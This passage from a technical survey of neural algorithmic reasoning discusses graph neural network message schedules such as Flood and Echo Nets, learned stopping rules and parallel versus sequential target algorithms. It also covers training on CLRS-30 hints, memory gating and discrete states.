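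Splitting works on every connected graph because each node divides its total equally among its nearer neighbours, so the shares add up to the original amount. A node can count its nearer neighbours during the broadcast if each of them sends a 1 and the aggregator sums these. However, division is nonlinear, so a learned version may fail for a node with more nearer neighbours than any node in the training set. The designer can avoid this by computing the divisor from the distances in advance and supplying its reciprocal, so the network only has to multiply.

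The other remedy is to restore single parents, as Chang's empty echoes do for lists. Anonymous nodes can't always choose a parent, because $b$ and $c$ may send $d$ identical messages. An exercise by Aspnes shows how extra information helps. The nodes sit at the corners of a hypercube, and the ring of four is the two-dimensional case, with binary addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. A node that knows its address can find its parent by replacing its rightmost 1 with a 0, so 11 reports only to 10. Collecting the total and broadcasting it then takes $2(n-1)$ messages. If nodes can tell their edges' directions apart but don't know their own addresses, they can all obtain the total by exchanging running sums along one direction at a time. Aspnes proves that this case requires on the order of $n \log_2 n$ messages. With 1,024 nodes, the method with addresses sends 2,046 messages and the one without sends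 10,240.

The exchanges between nodes equally distant from the origin can also cause values to be counted more than once. In a triangle with values 1, 2 and 3 and the origin at the 1, the other two nodes would each hold 5 after adding each other's values, and the origin would get 11 instead of 6. A network that computes a total therefore also has to learn to ignore these exchanges.

### Messages and sequential steps

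On the path of 100 nodes, one phase sends 99 messages out and 99 back, compared with 19,602 for the standard schedule. But the full phase takes 198 sequential steps when started from one end, compared with 99 for the standard network, which sends in both directions at once.

| 100-node graph | Schedule | Sequential steps | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path | Standard, as many rounds as the diameter | 99 | 19,602 |
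| Path | One phase from one end | 198 | 198 |
| Path | One phase from every node in turn | 14,900 | 19,800 |
| 10-by-10 grid | Standard, as many rounds as the diameter | 18 | 6,480 |
| 10-by-10 grid | One phase from a corner | 36 | 360 |

If no edges connect equally distant nodes, one phase sends as many messages as a single standard round. The schedule therefore cuts the number of messages by a factor of about the diameter, which is large on long graphs and small on compact ones. If the task needs two phases, this factor is halved. In the all-nodes mode, the schedule sends slightly more messages on the path than the standard network does.

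A more central origin reduces the number of steps but not the number of messages. From the middle of the path, the farthest node is 50 hops away, so a phase takes 100 steps instead of 198. No origin can cut the steps by much more than half, because the diameter is at most twice the distance from any node to its farthest node.

### What Mathys and colleagues prove

For every standard message-passing network with vectors of length $w$, there is a Flood and Echo Net that is at least as expressive and uses vectors of length $O(w)$ and no more messages (Theorem 4.1). The proof assumes a connected graph and simulates GIN, a sum-aggregating network that can distinguish as many graphs as any standard network. Each GIN round takes one phase to simulate.

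Each node's vector has two halves. One holds the node's old GIN vector, and the other collects a sum that starts at zero. During the broadcast, a node adds the old vectors of its nearer neighbours to the sum, and during the convergecast it adds those of its farther neighbours. Equally distant neighbours exchange messages in both passes, so the node adds their old vectors scaled by one half each time, which also guards against double counting. After the phase, the second half holds the sum of all neighbours' old vectors, exactly as in a GIN round. The final update then applies GIN's own function and resets the sum to zero. The proof depends on this update, which the paper's code omits.

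The claim that the simulation sends "at most as many messages" holds only up to a constant factor. A GIN round sends two messages along each edge. The simulation sends four along an edge between equally distant nodes and two along other edges, so the number almost doubles in a complete graph, where most edges join equally distant nodes. The simulation is also slower. On the 100-node path, five GIN rounds take five steps, while five phases from one end take 990. The standard schedule is therefore better for tasks that depend only on nearby nodes, and Mathys and colleagues also expect their design to help less on such tasks.

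Theorem 4.2 states that the Flood and Echo Net can distinguish some graphs that the 1-WL test cannot. The proof uses two rings of 11 nodes with extra edges. In one, every node also connects to the nodes two places away along the ring, and in the other to the nodes three places away. All nodes in both graphs have four neighbours, so 1-WL gives them all the same colour. Their distances from the origin differ:

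| | 1 hop away | 2 hops away | 3 hops away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra edges to nodes two places away | 4 nodes | 4 nodes | 2 nodes |
| Extra edges to nodes three places away | 4 nodes | 6 nodes | none |

The broadcast can give every node its distance, and the convergecast can report the largest one to the origin. It is 3 in the first graph and 2 in the second, whichever node is the origin. (The printed proof puts the larger distance at four, but the argument works just as well with three.)

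This example compares a network that has an origin with one whose nodes are all alike. A standard network with one marked node and enough rounds could compute the same distances and separate the same two graphs. The additional power here therefore comes from marking a node, and the wave is an efficient way to use that mark.

Lemma 4.3 shows that the Flood and Echo Net can solve some tasks with only $O(m)$ messages, while every standard network needs on the order of $nm$. The proof uses tasks where an answer depends on information from across the graph. For these tasks, a standard network sends $2m$ messages per round and needs about as many rounds as the graph's diameter, which is of order $n$ on long graphs.

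The Flood and Echo Net solves these tasks, including prefix sum, in one phase from a suitable origin. In another of the tasks, the graph is a tree with two marked nodes, and every node must decide whether it lies on the path between them. One marked node is the origin. In the convergecast, the other sends a 1 towards it, each node that receives a 1 passes it on, and all other nodes send a 0. The nodes that sent or received a 1 are exactly those on the path.

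The lemma compares the new schedule with networks in which every node sends in every round. It doesn't rule out other schedules that send few messages, such as Chang's much older algorithm.

### Requirements and running time

A single origin reaches only its own connected component. Nodes elsewhere have no finite distance from it and never receive a message. The all-nodes mode gives every component its own origins, and it did better than a single origin on the data sets with disconnected graphs. Choosing one origin per component would achieve something similar with far fewer messages. Neither method can carry information between components, because no edges connect them.

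The schedule also requires each node's distance from the source before the learned computation starts. An ordinary breadth-first search finds these distances quickly, but for some tasks it also solves most of the problem. If the task is itself breadth-first search, the network has to choose, for each node, a neighbour that precedes it on a shortest path from the source. Any neighbour closer to the source is a valid choice, and only these neighbours send messages to the node in the outward step. The network only has to learn which of them the benchmark's tie-breaking rule selects, so good results on this task are largely due to the schedule.

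The convergecast can also overload the nodes near the origin. A maximum or a total fits in a single number, but Chang's list of names grows with the network, and an echo may have to carry all $n$ of them. A vector of 32 numbers cannot hold an arbitrarily long list. Mathys and colleagues assume the graph has no such bottleneck and do not claim to solve the problem.

Sending fewer messages does not necessarily shorten the running time. When the Flood and Echo Net starts from one end of a path, only one node sends in each step, so most of a graphics processor's parallel capacity goes unused. Mathys and colleagues measured the effect on paths of 100 nodes. A recurrent GNN with the standard schedule sent 23,760 messages over 120 rounds and took 0.066 milliseconds per graph. The Flood and Echo Net, running two phases from the marked end, sent 396 messages, a sixtieth as many, but took 0.422 milliseconds,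 about six times as long.

With a random origin, the time fell to 0.315 milliseconds, about three quarters of the time with the origin at an end of the path. This ratio is expected because the farther end of the path is on average 74.5 hops from a random node and 99 hops from an end node. The all-nodes mode took 31 milliseconds because the code ran the origins one after another. The code also masks out unneeded messages, so an implementation that processed only the active nodes could save memory.

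A path is the worst case for the Flood and Echo Net in this comparison, because its steps grow with distance, while the recurrent network's rounds grew with the number of nodes. If a graph has a million nodes but none is more than ten hops from the origin, two phases take 40 steps outward and inward, plus at most 40 exchanges between equally distant nodes. At 1.2 rounds per node, the recurrent network would run for 1.2 million rounds. It could instead stop after a number of rounds equal to the diameter, which is at most 20 here. It would then need fewer sequential steps than the Flood and Echo Net but more messages.

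## Choosing among synchronous, parallel and asynchronous schedules

The Flood and Echo Net fixes in advance which nodes send messages in each step. Other designs let every node send in every round and vary the number of rounds, the links or the algorithm the network imitates. A few learn the schedule during training.

### Repeating one layer on larger graphs

The simplest alternative is to run a recurrent GNN for more rounds on larger graphs. In *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer (2022) trained recurrent GNNs on small graphs and ran them on much larger ones. They credit the networks' ability to handle larger graphs to skip connections (which carry earlier values past a layer), regularisation of the node vectors, and edge convolutions (which compute each message from the vectors at both ends of an edge).

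The designer still has to set the number of rounds. Mathys and colleagues ran this design for $1.2n$ rounds on a graph of $n$ nodes when they compared it with their own. Setting the number by the diameter can give too few rounds when edges have lengths, because the shortest route between two nodes can pass through every other node even if an edge joins them directly. Bellman-Ford can then need $n-1$ rounds on a graph of diameter one.

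A GNN needs enough rounds for each node to receive the information it needs, but small errors can build up if there are too many. Mathys and colleagues limited GIN, their non-recurrent baseline, to five rounds because it became unstable with more. In *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025) trace several problems of deep GNNs to vanishing gradients. The gradient, which training uses to adjust parameters, can shrink each time it passes back through a round. If each round multiplies it by 0.9, less than 0.003% is left after 100 rounds. Arroyo and colleagues propose treating the GNN as a recurrent model and borrowing a remedy from state-space models, another kind of sequence network.

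A test has to distinguish errors caused by too few rounds from failures to generalise. *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) does this with shortest paths on graphs of 300 to 350 nodes. The training labels cover distances of up to 21 hops, and the test labels up to 40. The networks that use only the original graph have enough rounds for distances of up to 30 hops, so a shortage of rounds cannot explain their errors between 22 and 30 hops.

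### Learning when to stop

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, let the network learn the number of rounds. After round $k$, a small network summarises all the node vectors and computes a confidence $c_k$ between 0 and 1 that the work is finished. The result of round $k$ then gets the weight

$$p_k = c_k \prod_{i<k} (1 - c_i)$$

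The output is the weighted sum of the results from all rounds. The loop ends when the remaining weight, the product of all the factors $(1-c_i)$ so far, falls below a threshold. For example, suppose the confidence is 0 until round 20, 0.9 in round 20 and 0.95 in round 21. These two rounds get weights of 0.9 and 0.095, which leaves 0.005, so with a threshold of 0.01 the network stops after round 21. Because the output changes smoothly with the confidences, training can adjust them from the final answers alone, without labels for when to stop.

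Because the confidence never reaches exactly zero, long runs can use up most of the weight before the answer is ready. At a confidence of 0.01 per round, for example, 500 rounds use up more than 99% of it. Tang and colleagues add a correction that makes the confidence decay, so the network can run for much longer.

Training used graphs of 4 to 33 nodes, and testing used 1,000-node lobster graphs, which are trees whose nodes all lie within two hops of a central path. The task was to find shortest paths, measured by the number of edges.

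| How the network sets the number of rounds | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Learned stopping rule | 100% |
| One layer repeated as many times as the largest graph has nodes | 91.7% |
| Adaptive computation time, an older stopping rule that favours short runs | 52.7% |
| 30 separate layers | 50–54% |

Tang and colleagues suspect that unnecessary rounds caused the errors in the repeated layer. Their learned rule used about half as many rounds as there were hops between the source and the target, which is the minimum because information from the two ends can meet in the middle.

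A stopping rule helps only if the layer itself is suitable. When Tang and colleagues replaced their layer, which imitates a Bellman-Ford step, with two standard ones, the success rate fell to 2.9% and 1.4%. The rule itself can also generalise badly. On paths with edge lengths like those in training, the network with the rule had a relative error of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the one with 30 fixed layers. When the lengths were about 16 times greater, the error with the rule was 0.08, while the error with fixed layers stayed at 0.03. The function that computes the confidence does not scale with its inputs, unlike the rest of the network.

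### Changing the links

Pointer graph networks shorten the distances instead of adding rounds. In the main experiments of Veličković and colleagues, each operation names two nodes, and the network has to report whether a path connects them and then link them if there is none. One operation runs as follows:

1. An encoder combines each node's vector with a mark showing whether the operation names that node.
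2. The nodes exchange one round of messages along the current pointers, in both directions, and take the maximum.
3. A decoder answers the question from all the node vectors.
4. A masking network selects the nodes whose pointers may change, and each of these points to the node with the highest attention score.

The masks matter most on larger inputs. On 20 nodes, the network's F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false connections, with 1 being perfect) was 0.895 with masks and 0.910 without them. On 100 nodes, it was 0.866 with masks and 0.499 without them. Without masks, the network rewrites every pointer after every operation, so each operation can damage correct ones.

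One round per operation was enough here, and using more did not significantly improve the results. Veličković and colleagues expect harder tasks to need a number of rounds that depends on input size, so the pointers do not remove the need to determine when to stop.

The trained network also departed from the data structure it was supposed to copy. When the operations joined nodes one after another in a row, the correct pointers formed a long chain, but the network built a valid structure half as deep, which takes fewer rounds to cross. In a harder task that also removes links, it scored 0.636 on 200 nodes, about the same as a network given the correct pointers (0.619). The original data structures suit a single processor that follows pointers one at a time, and a GNN can do better with a shallower structure.

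### Parallel and sequential target algorithms

Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, apply the same reasoning to whole algorithms. All the nodes of a GNN compute in every round, but a sequential algorithm performs one operation at a time. If each node performs one basic operation per round, the share of useful work is

$$\eta = \frac{\text{operations the algorithm needs}}{\text{nodes} \times \text{rounds}}$$

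A sequential algorithm with $C$ operations takes $C$ rounds, so on $n$ nodes the share of node updates that do useful work is $C/(nC) = 1/n$. Binary search through 64 items takes about six comparisons, while the GNN updates 64 nodes in each of six rounds. The GNN also has to learn to make idle nodes ignore incoming messages, as a standard GNN does when it imitates a wave. In a parallel search, all nodes compare their items with the target simultaneously, and the answer is the lowest matching position.

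Engelmayer and colleagues compared bubble sort with odd-even transposition sort. The odd-even algorithm first compares the items in positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, then those in positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, swapping any pair that is out of order. The list 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2, 4 after one round and 1, 2, 3, 4 after the next. For 64 items, it needs at most 64 parallel rounds, whereas bubble sort can need 2,016 comparisons, one after another.

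They also compared two ways to find strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. Kosaraju's sequential algorithm uses depth-first search. The more parallel algorithm picks a node and runs two breadth-first searches at once, one along the edges and one against them. The nodes that both searches reach form a component, and the algorithm repeats this for the remaining nodes.

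Each network was trained on inputs of 4 to 16 items or nodes and tested on inputs of 64. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Network | Sorting, sequential | Sorting, parallel | Components, sequential | Components, parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Sets | 57.5% | 77.8% | 26.2% | 41.1% |
| Graph attention | 28.6% | 34.3% | 28.9% | 76.6% |
| Message passing | 34.5% | 52.4% | 34.0% | 75.0% |
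| Pointer graph network | 50.9% | 62.0% | 35.1% | 82.3% |

All four networks learned parallel search perfectly, while their scores on binary search ranged from 3.4% to 79.8%. Training on odd-even sort took less than a quarter of the time needed for bubble sort.

The sorting results are less certain than they look. The message-passing network's scores on parallel sorting had a standard deviation of 23 points, and with vectors of 8 numbers it did better on bubble sort (40.8%) than on odd-even sort (30.6%). The gains on components are larger and steadier, but having fewer idle nodes may not be the reason. In the worst case, both component algorithms have the same share of useful work, and Engelmayer and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is only loosely related to accuracy. Depth-first search was already known to be hard for GNNs and breadth-first search to be easy, so replacing the first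 with the second could explain much of the improvement.

A parallel version isn't always available. Depth-first search with a fixed order for visiting neighbours, for example, is considered inherently sequential. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* instead adds a stack to the network, so that the network can store part of its state and recall it later, as a recursive program does when a call returns.

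### When the order of messages does not matter

In breadth-first search, updating idle nodes does no harm, because repeating the same update leaves a finished node unchanged. *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles* (Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues, 2023) works out which updates have this property. The question comes from asynchronous computing, where messages arrive at unpredictable times and there are no common rounds. Distributed systems can handle this by adding a synchronizer, which *A Near-Optimal Deterministic Distributed Synchronizer* (2023) defines as a module that lets any synchronous algorithm run correctly in an asynchronous network. Dudzik and colleagues keep the GNN synchronous but design it to give the same result under various forms of asynchronous execution.

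Suppose a node with state $s$ receives messages $m$ and $n$. Let $\oplus$ be the aggregator and $\phi$ the update. The node can process the messages one at a time if

$$\phi(s,\, m \oplus n) = \phi\big(\phi(s, m),\, n\big)$$

Taking the minimum in both places satisfies this condition, since both sides equal the smallest of the three numbers. Addition also satisfies it, but an update that averages the state with the mean of the messages does not. With $s = 7$, $m = 5$ and $n = 3$, this update gives 5.5 if the messages arrive together and 4.5 if 5 arrives before 3.

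Addition fails when nodes pass on their results. In a standard GNN, a node sends its whole new state after each update. If it updates after each message, its neighbour receives $s \oplus m$ and then $s \oplus m \oplus n$. Receiving both must have the same effect as receiving only the final value:

$$(s \oplus m) \oplus (s \oplus m \oplus n) = s \oplus m \oplus n$$

This holds if $a \oplus a = a$ for every $a$, a property called idempotence. With the same numbers and a minimum, the neighbour receives 5 and then 3, and keeps 3. With a sum, it receives 12 and then 15, and ends up with 27 instead of 15.

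The failure comes from sending the whole state again. The paper's general condition, which gives it its "cocycles", is that what a node sends after receiving two messages together must equal the combination of what it sends after receiving each in turn. Adding numbers with carries meets this condition. A node that holds the digit 7 and receives 5 keeps 2 and sends a carry of 1. If it then receives 9, it keeps 1 and sends another carry of 1. If it had received 14 at once, it would have kept 1 and sent a carry of 2. A sum can therefore work asynchronously if nodes send only what is new, although on a graph with cycles the additions could circulate forever.

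The message function has to meet a condition too, if nodes are to send before their own values are final. For Bellman-Ford, with an edge of length $w$, it is

$$\min(a, b) + w = \min(a + w,\; b + w)$$

The final result is then correct even if a correction arrives late. In the earlier four-node example, $b$ might send the target a distance of 8 before it learns of the shorter route through $a$. When the correct distance of 6 arrives, the target takes the minimum, so the 8 has no further effect. Dudzik and colleagues prove that Bellman-Ford meets all these conditions. To make it terminate, they let a node send only when its distance has improved.

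One experiment compared three networks on thirty textbook algorithms. The first aggregated with sums, the second took a maximum in both the aggregator and the update, and the last also used maximums but added a message function designed to meet the third condition. Networks that met more of the conditions ranked higher overall. Both networks with maximums generalised much better than the sum network on breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and Floyd-Warshall. On sequential algorithms such as depth-first search, the added message function made results less variable or more accurate.

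The comparison with the sum network is weak evidence about asynchrony by itself, because a maximum already suits these algorithms better than a sum. The comparison between the two networks that use maximums is more informative, but the third network meets its extra condition only approximately. Dudzik and colleagues replaced the maximum in its message function with a smooth substitute, which is easier to train.

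### Nodes that choose when to communicate

Dudzik and colleagues contrast their approach with two designs that change the execution itself. In Faber and Wattenhofer's asynchronous message passing, a node reacts to each message as it arrives instead of waiting to combine all its neighbours' messages. It can therefore treat each message differently, as a processor in a distributed algorithm does. Finkelshtein and colleagues' cooperative graph neural networks keep common rounds, but each node chooses in every round whether to listen, broadcast, do both or do neither.

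Such a network could in principle learn to flood a graph, with each node waiting for the message and then broadcasting it once. This would avoid most unnecessary messages without needing the distances from an origin in advance. However, training has to find the schedule as well as the update, and errors compound over long distances. On a path of 100 nodes, 98 nodes have to relay a message from one end to the other. If each has only one chance to relay it and succeeds with a probability of 95%, the message arrives less than 1% of the time.

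### Which schedule suits which algorithm

| Kind of algorithm | Suitable schedule | What the designer has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers depend only on nodes a few hops away | All nodes send, fixed number of rounds | The number of rounds |
| Repeated minimums or maximums, such as Bellman-Ford | All nodes send, one layer repeated | Enough rounds, or a stopping rule |
| Totals over the whole graph | Broadcast and convergecast | An origin and protection against double counting |
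| Searching and sorting | All nodes send, trained on a parallel algorithm | The parallel algorithm's steps |
| Operations on a changing data structure | Messages along learned pointers | The correct pointers during training |
| Depth-first search and other sequential algorithms | One move per round | Memory for backing up, such as a stack |

Letting nodes choose when to communicate makes sense mainly for tasks where no known algorithm provides a schedule. If the network can compute exact minimums or maximums, repeating one layer is the safest choice, because extra rounds cannot change a correct answer.

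## Training on the algorithm's intermediate steps: CLRS-30

After choosing the update rule and the schedule, the designer has to decide whether to train the network on the algorithm's final answers alone or also on hints, the recorded intermediate states. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from CLRS-30, a benchmark that *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced to make results from different papers comparable. It consists of thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and is named after the initials of the textbook's four authors.

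### Thirty algorithms as graphs

Veličković and colleagues started from 94 algorithms and data structures in the textbook. They dropped NP-hard problems because they needed reliable answers for large inputs. They also dropped algorithms that output numbers, because scores for these depend on how a network represents numbers, and algorithms that need extra memory as they run, such as merge sort. Twelve of the remaining thirty work on graphs. The others sort, search, match strings, solve geometric problems, or use greedy methods, dynamic programming or divide and conquer.

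CLRS-30 represents every input as a graph, even a list or a string. Each list item or character becomes a node. Each node has a position between 0 and 1, which records the order of a list and breaks ties. By default, every node exchanges messages with every other node, and the edge features show which pairs the original graph connects.

The training set has 1,000 runs of each algorithm on inputs of 16 nodes, and the test set usually has 32 runs on inputs of 64 nodes. The score is micro-F1, which pools all the predictions in the test set. When the model must predict exactly one other node for each node, micro-F1 is the share of nodes for which the prediction is correct.

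The benchmark's designers tried to make each hint predictable from the previous one in a single round of messages. In the textbook's insertion sort, for example, each item moves back one place at a time, so sorting 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 takes eight swaps. The hints record only the four insertions, because a GNN can compare an item with all the others at once and find its place in one round.

### Two steps of Bellman-Ford

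The earlier four-node graph can serve as a training example. Its edges are $s$–$a$ of length 2, $s$–$b$ of length 5, $a$–$b$ of length 1 and $b$–$t$ of length 3. The inputs are the positions, the edge lengths and a mark on the source $s$. The hints are each node's current distance, whether the search has reached it, and its predecessor on the best route so far. A node without a predecessor points to itself.

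| | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hint after round 1: distance | 0 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Hint after round 1: reached | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hint after round 1: predecessor | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ | $t$ |
| Hint after round 2: distance | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Hint after round 2: reached | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hint after round 2: predecessor | $s$ | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| Final output: predecessor | $s$ | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ |

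To compute the second round, the encoder passes each input and each current hint through its own linear layer and adds up the results. In the version by Ibarz and colleagues, this gives a vector $x_i$ of 128 numbers for every node $i$, a vector $e_{ij}$ for every pair of nodes and a vector $g$ for the whole graph. The processor then joins $x_i$ to the node's vector from the previous round, written $h_i^{(t-1)}$, and exchanges messages:

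$$z_i^{(t)} = x_i^{(t)} \,\|\, h_i^{(t-1)}$$

$$m_i^{(t)} = \max_j f_m\big(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}^{(t)}, g^{(t)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(t)} = f_r\big(z_i^{(t)}, m_i^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $f_m$ and $f_r$ are small networks. At node $b$, a well-trained $f_m$ computes a candidate distance of $2+1=3$ for the message from $a$ and 5 for the message from $s$. If the messages encode these distances as negative numbers, the maximum selects the distance of 3. The new vector at $b$ must also identify $a$ as the sender, because $b$'s predecessor changes.

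Finally, the decoder predicts the next hints. Linear layers give the distance and the "reached" mark. For the predecessor, the decoder scores every pair of nodes, and $b$ points to the other node in its highest-scoring pair. The predicted hints go back to the encoder for round 3.

Training reduces the sum of two errors:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

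The first is the error in the final answer, and the second is the average error in the hints over $T$ steps. In round 3, the distance at $t$ falls from 8 to 6, but its predecessor stays the same. The final score counts only predecessors, so a network that kept the distance at 8 would still get a perfect score.

The baselines also run for exactly as many steps as the true algorithm, even at test time, so they do not have to learn when to stop.

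### Hints or final answers only

Training a network to follow a particular algorithm requires more than final answers, such as hints, because different algorithms can return the same answers. All four sorting algorithms in CLRS-30, for example, return the same list and differ only in their hints.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) argue in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* that hints can also have drawbacks. Someone has to design them for each algorithm, and hints that suit one kind of network may not suit another. They can also force a parallel network to work sequentially. In a test on insertion sort, the network trained without hints settled almost all of its final pointers in the first few steps, while the network trained with hints changed them more gradually.

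Their own method trains on final answers but still feeds the decoder's predictions back to the encoder. The network can use any values in place of the hints. They also remove the position numbers from tasks whose answers do not depend on them.

For some tasks, including sorting and minimum spanning trees, training includes an extra term based on pairs of inputs. The lists 5, 2, 4 and 90, 10, 30 have the same relative order, so any algorithm that sorts by comparing items treats them identically. The extra term pushes the network to produce similar vectors for both lists at every step. With these changes, the network scored 98.7% on sorting, compared with a previous best of 95.2%.

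Sorting is a favourable case for this method because it is easy to tell which lists should lead to the same steps. The paired inputs also encode knowledge about a whole family of algorithms, so the experiment compares two ways of supplying that knowledge, and only partly compares training with and without hints.

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, use hints to generate different inputs for which the algorithm's next step is the same. For instance, a step of bubble sort compares only two items, so changing the others doesn't affect that step. Training the network to make the same prediction for these inputs improved scores on larger inputs by up to a factor of three.

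Training a network to predict hints does not ensure that it follows them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, the hint error hardly fell during the first 1,000 training steps, while the output error fell quickly.

### True or predicted hints

Teacher forcing corrects the network during training by giving it the true hint after a step. The 2022 baselines did this with probability 0.5 at each step, so during training the network had about a 0.1% chance of having to continue from its own predictions for ten steps in a row. At test time, it has to use its own predictions at every step.

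Veličković and colleagues made this choice because, when hints were numbers, errors grew at every step until training became unstable. Ibarz and colleagues instead fixed the instability by starting training with smaller weights for numerical hints and limiting the size of each parameter update. They also fed predictions back as probabilities instead of firm choices, so that training could adjust the earlier steps that produced them.

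These changes made it possible to stop using true hints altogether. Restoring teacher forcing lowered scores on the sorting algorithms and on Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees, although it improved simple string matching. In a network trained on all thirty algorithms, removing teacher forcing had the largest effect of any improvement tested. Training on predicted hints is therefore the better default for a new task, as long as training stays stable.

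### One algorithm or thirty

Ibarz and colleagues trained a single processor on all thirty algorithms, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. Long runs took too much memory, so they cut them into segments of 16 steps. This unexpectedly raised the average score, and only Bellman-Ford did worse. The shared processor's average score was about the same as that of thirty networks trained separately.

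Equal averages can conceal large changes in both directions. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, report scores for a similar baseline trained both ways:

| Algorithm | Trained alone | Trained on all thirty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matching | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| Quicksort | 47.9% | 75.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 87.5% |
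| Bellman-Ford | 97.7% | 87.2% |
| Simple string matching | 80.3% | 46.7% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of all thirty | 73.2% | 73.3% |

Shared training seems to help most with algorithms that a network fails to learn when trained on them alone. It lowered Bellman-Ford's score by ten points here, although learning Bellman-Ford together with breadth-first search had helped in the 2019 experiments. For someone who needs a network to learn one algorithm, there is better evidence for adding a closely related algorithm to the training than for adding 29 assorted ones.

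### Memory or only the current state

The processor described above receives the current hints and its own vectors from the previous round. Bohde and colleagues argue that these vectors are unnecessary because a CLRS-30 hint contains the algorithm's complete state, which determines the next step. Anything else the network retains can only add noise, which may matter more on larger inputs.

The first design, ForgetNet, drops $h_i^{(t-1)}$ from the processor's input. It beat the baseline on 23 of the 30 algorithms but did worse on some others, including Floyd-Warshall. Early in training the predicted hints are mostly wrong, and without the old vectors the network has no other information about earlier steps, so errors accumulate.

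The second design, G-ForgetNet, uses a gate to control how much of the old vector gets through:

$$z_i^{(t)} = x_i^{(t)} \,\|\, \big(q_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}\big)$$

The gate $q_i$ contains numbers between 0 and 1, which multiply the entries of the old vector one by one. A small network computes these numbers, and the training error includes a penalty on their size. The model can therefore use its memory early in training but learns to stop using it later. On Floyd-Warshall, the amount of memory passing through the gate fell almost to zero.

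| Algorithm | Full memory | No memory | Gated memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Simple string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |
| Average of all thirty | 73.2% | 79.0% | 82.9% |

The gated network beat the baseline on every algorithm. Without the penalty, its average was 79.3%, so most of its advantage over ForgetNet depends on penalizing the use of memory. On depth-first search, however, removing memory from the start worked much better.

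The argument against memory applies only if the hints are complete. A network trained on final answers, or on hints that leave out part of the state, still needs somewhere to store what it has computed.

### Discrete or continuous states

Even without the old vectors, predicted hints may be slightly wrong, and small errors can grow over a long run. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) prevents this by restricting every node and edge to a fixed, finite set of states, such as "visited" or "not visited". At the end of each step, the network replaces each computed vector with one of these states. Gradients can't pass through this discrete choice, so training uses a smooth approximation that gradually becomes sharper.

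Two other parts of the design support this. Each node selects a single incoming message, which avoids the dilution that affects a softmax on large graphs. Numbers such as edge lengths stay outside the states and are used only to break ties between otherwise equally important messages, for example in favour of the smallest number.

The network changes these numbers through a few exact operations. If $s_i$ is the number at node $i$ and $s_{ji}$ the number on the edge from $j$ to $i$, the update is

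$$s_i \leftarrow \text{inc}(x_i) + \text{keep}(x_i)\, s_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \text{push}(e_{ji})\, s_{ji}$$

The functions inc, keep and push depend only on the discrete states, and each returns 0 or 1. A similar rule lets a node add its number to the one on an edge. In the four-node example, $a$ can add its distance of 2 to the length of the edge to $b$, which is 1. The edge then passes the total of 3 to $b$, which discards its old 5. The network only has to learn when to add, because the addition itself is built in, so a slightly wrong learned weight can't distort long distances.

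Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report perfect test scores on six tasks, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, both with separate networks and with one network for all six. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes and the test graphs up to 1,600. Because a node in this design has finitely many states and can receive finitely many messages, one can also prove a network correct by checking every combination against the algorithm.

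These results are much stronger than a high average on CLRS-30 but cover a narrower range of tasks. The six tasks come from a different benchmark, with slightly modified hints, and the network still receives the correct number of steps. The design would need additions to handle algorithms that combine values on several edges, such as Floyd-Warshall.

The right rule can also be hard to learn, even with discrete states. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* adapts the approach to insertion sort, with the list laid out as a chain. With extra training targets for the state of the algorithm's inner loop, a network trained on lists of 16 items correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items. Without those targets, it failed even on lists of 16.

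### Reconstructing the current state

In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to improve the encoder, which most earlier designs had left as a set of linear layers. They add a second group of decoders that has to recover the current hints from the encoder's output, which penalises the encoder for losing information before the processor can use it. They also add a GNN layer to the encoder, so each node's vector already reflects its neighbours.

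A further version, M-ReNAR, hides some of the hints from the encoder and trains it to fill them in. In depth-first search, for example, a node that the search has discovered but not finished must be grey, so the colour follows from the recorded discovery and finish times. The encoder must learn this connection to fill in the colour.

Reconstruction with the new encoder raised the average score from 83.6% to 87.1%, and hiding hints raised it further to 88.4%. On depth-first search, the version without hidden hints raised the score from around 60% to nearly 100%. Average training time rose from 0.52 GPU hours to 0.79 without hidden hints and 1.30 with them.

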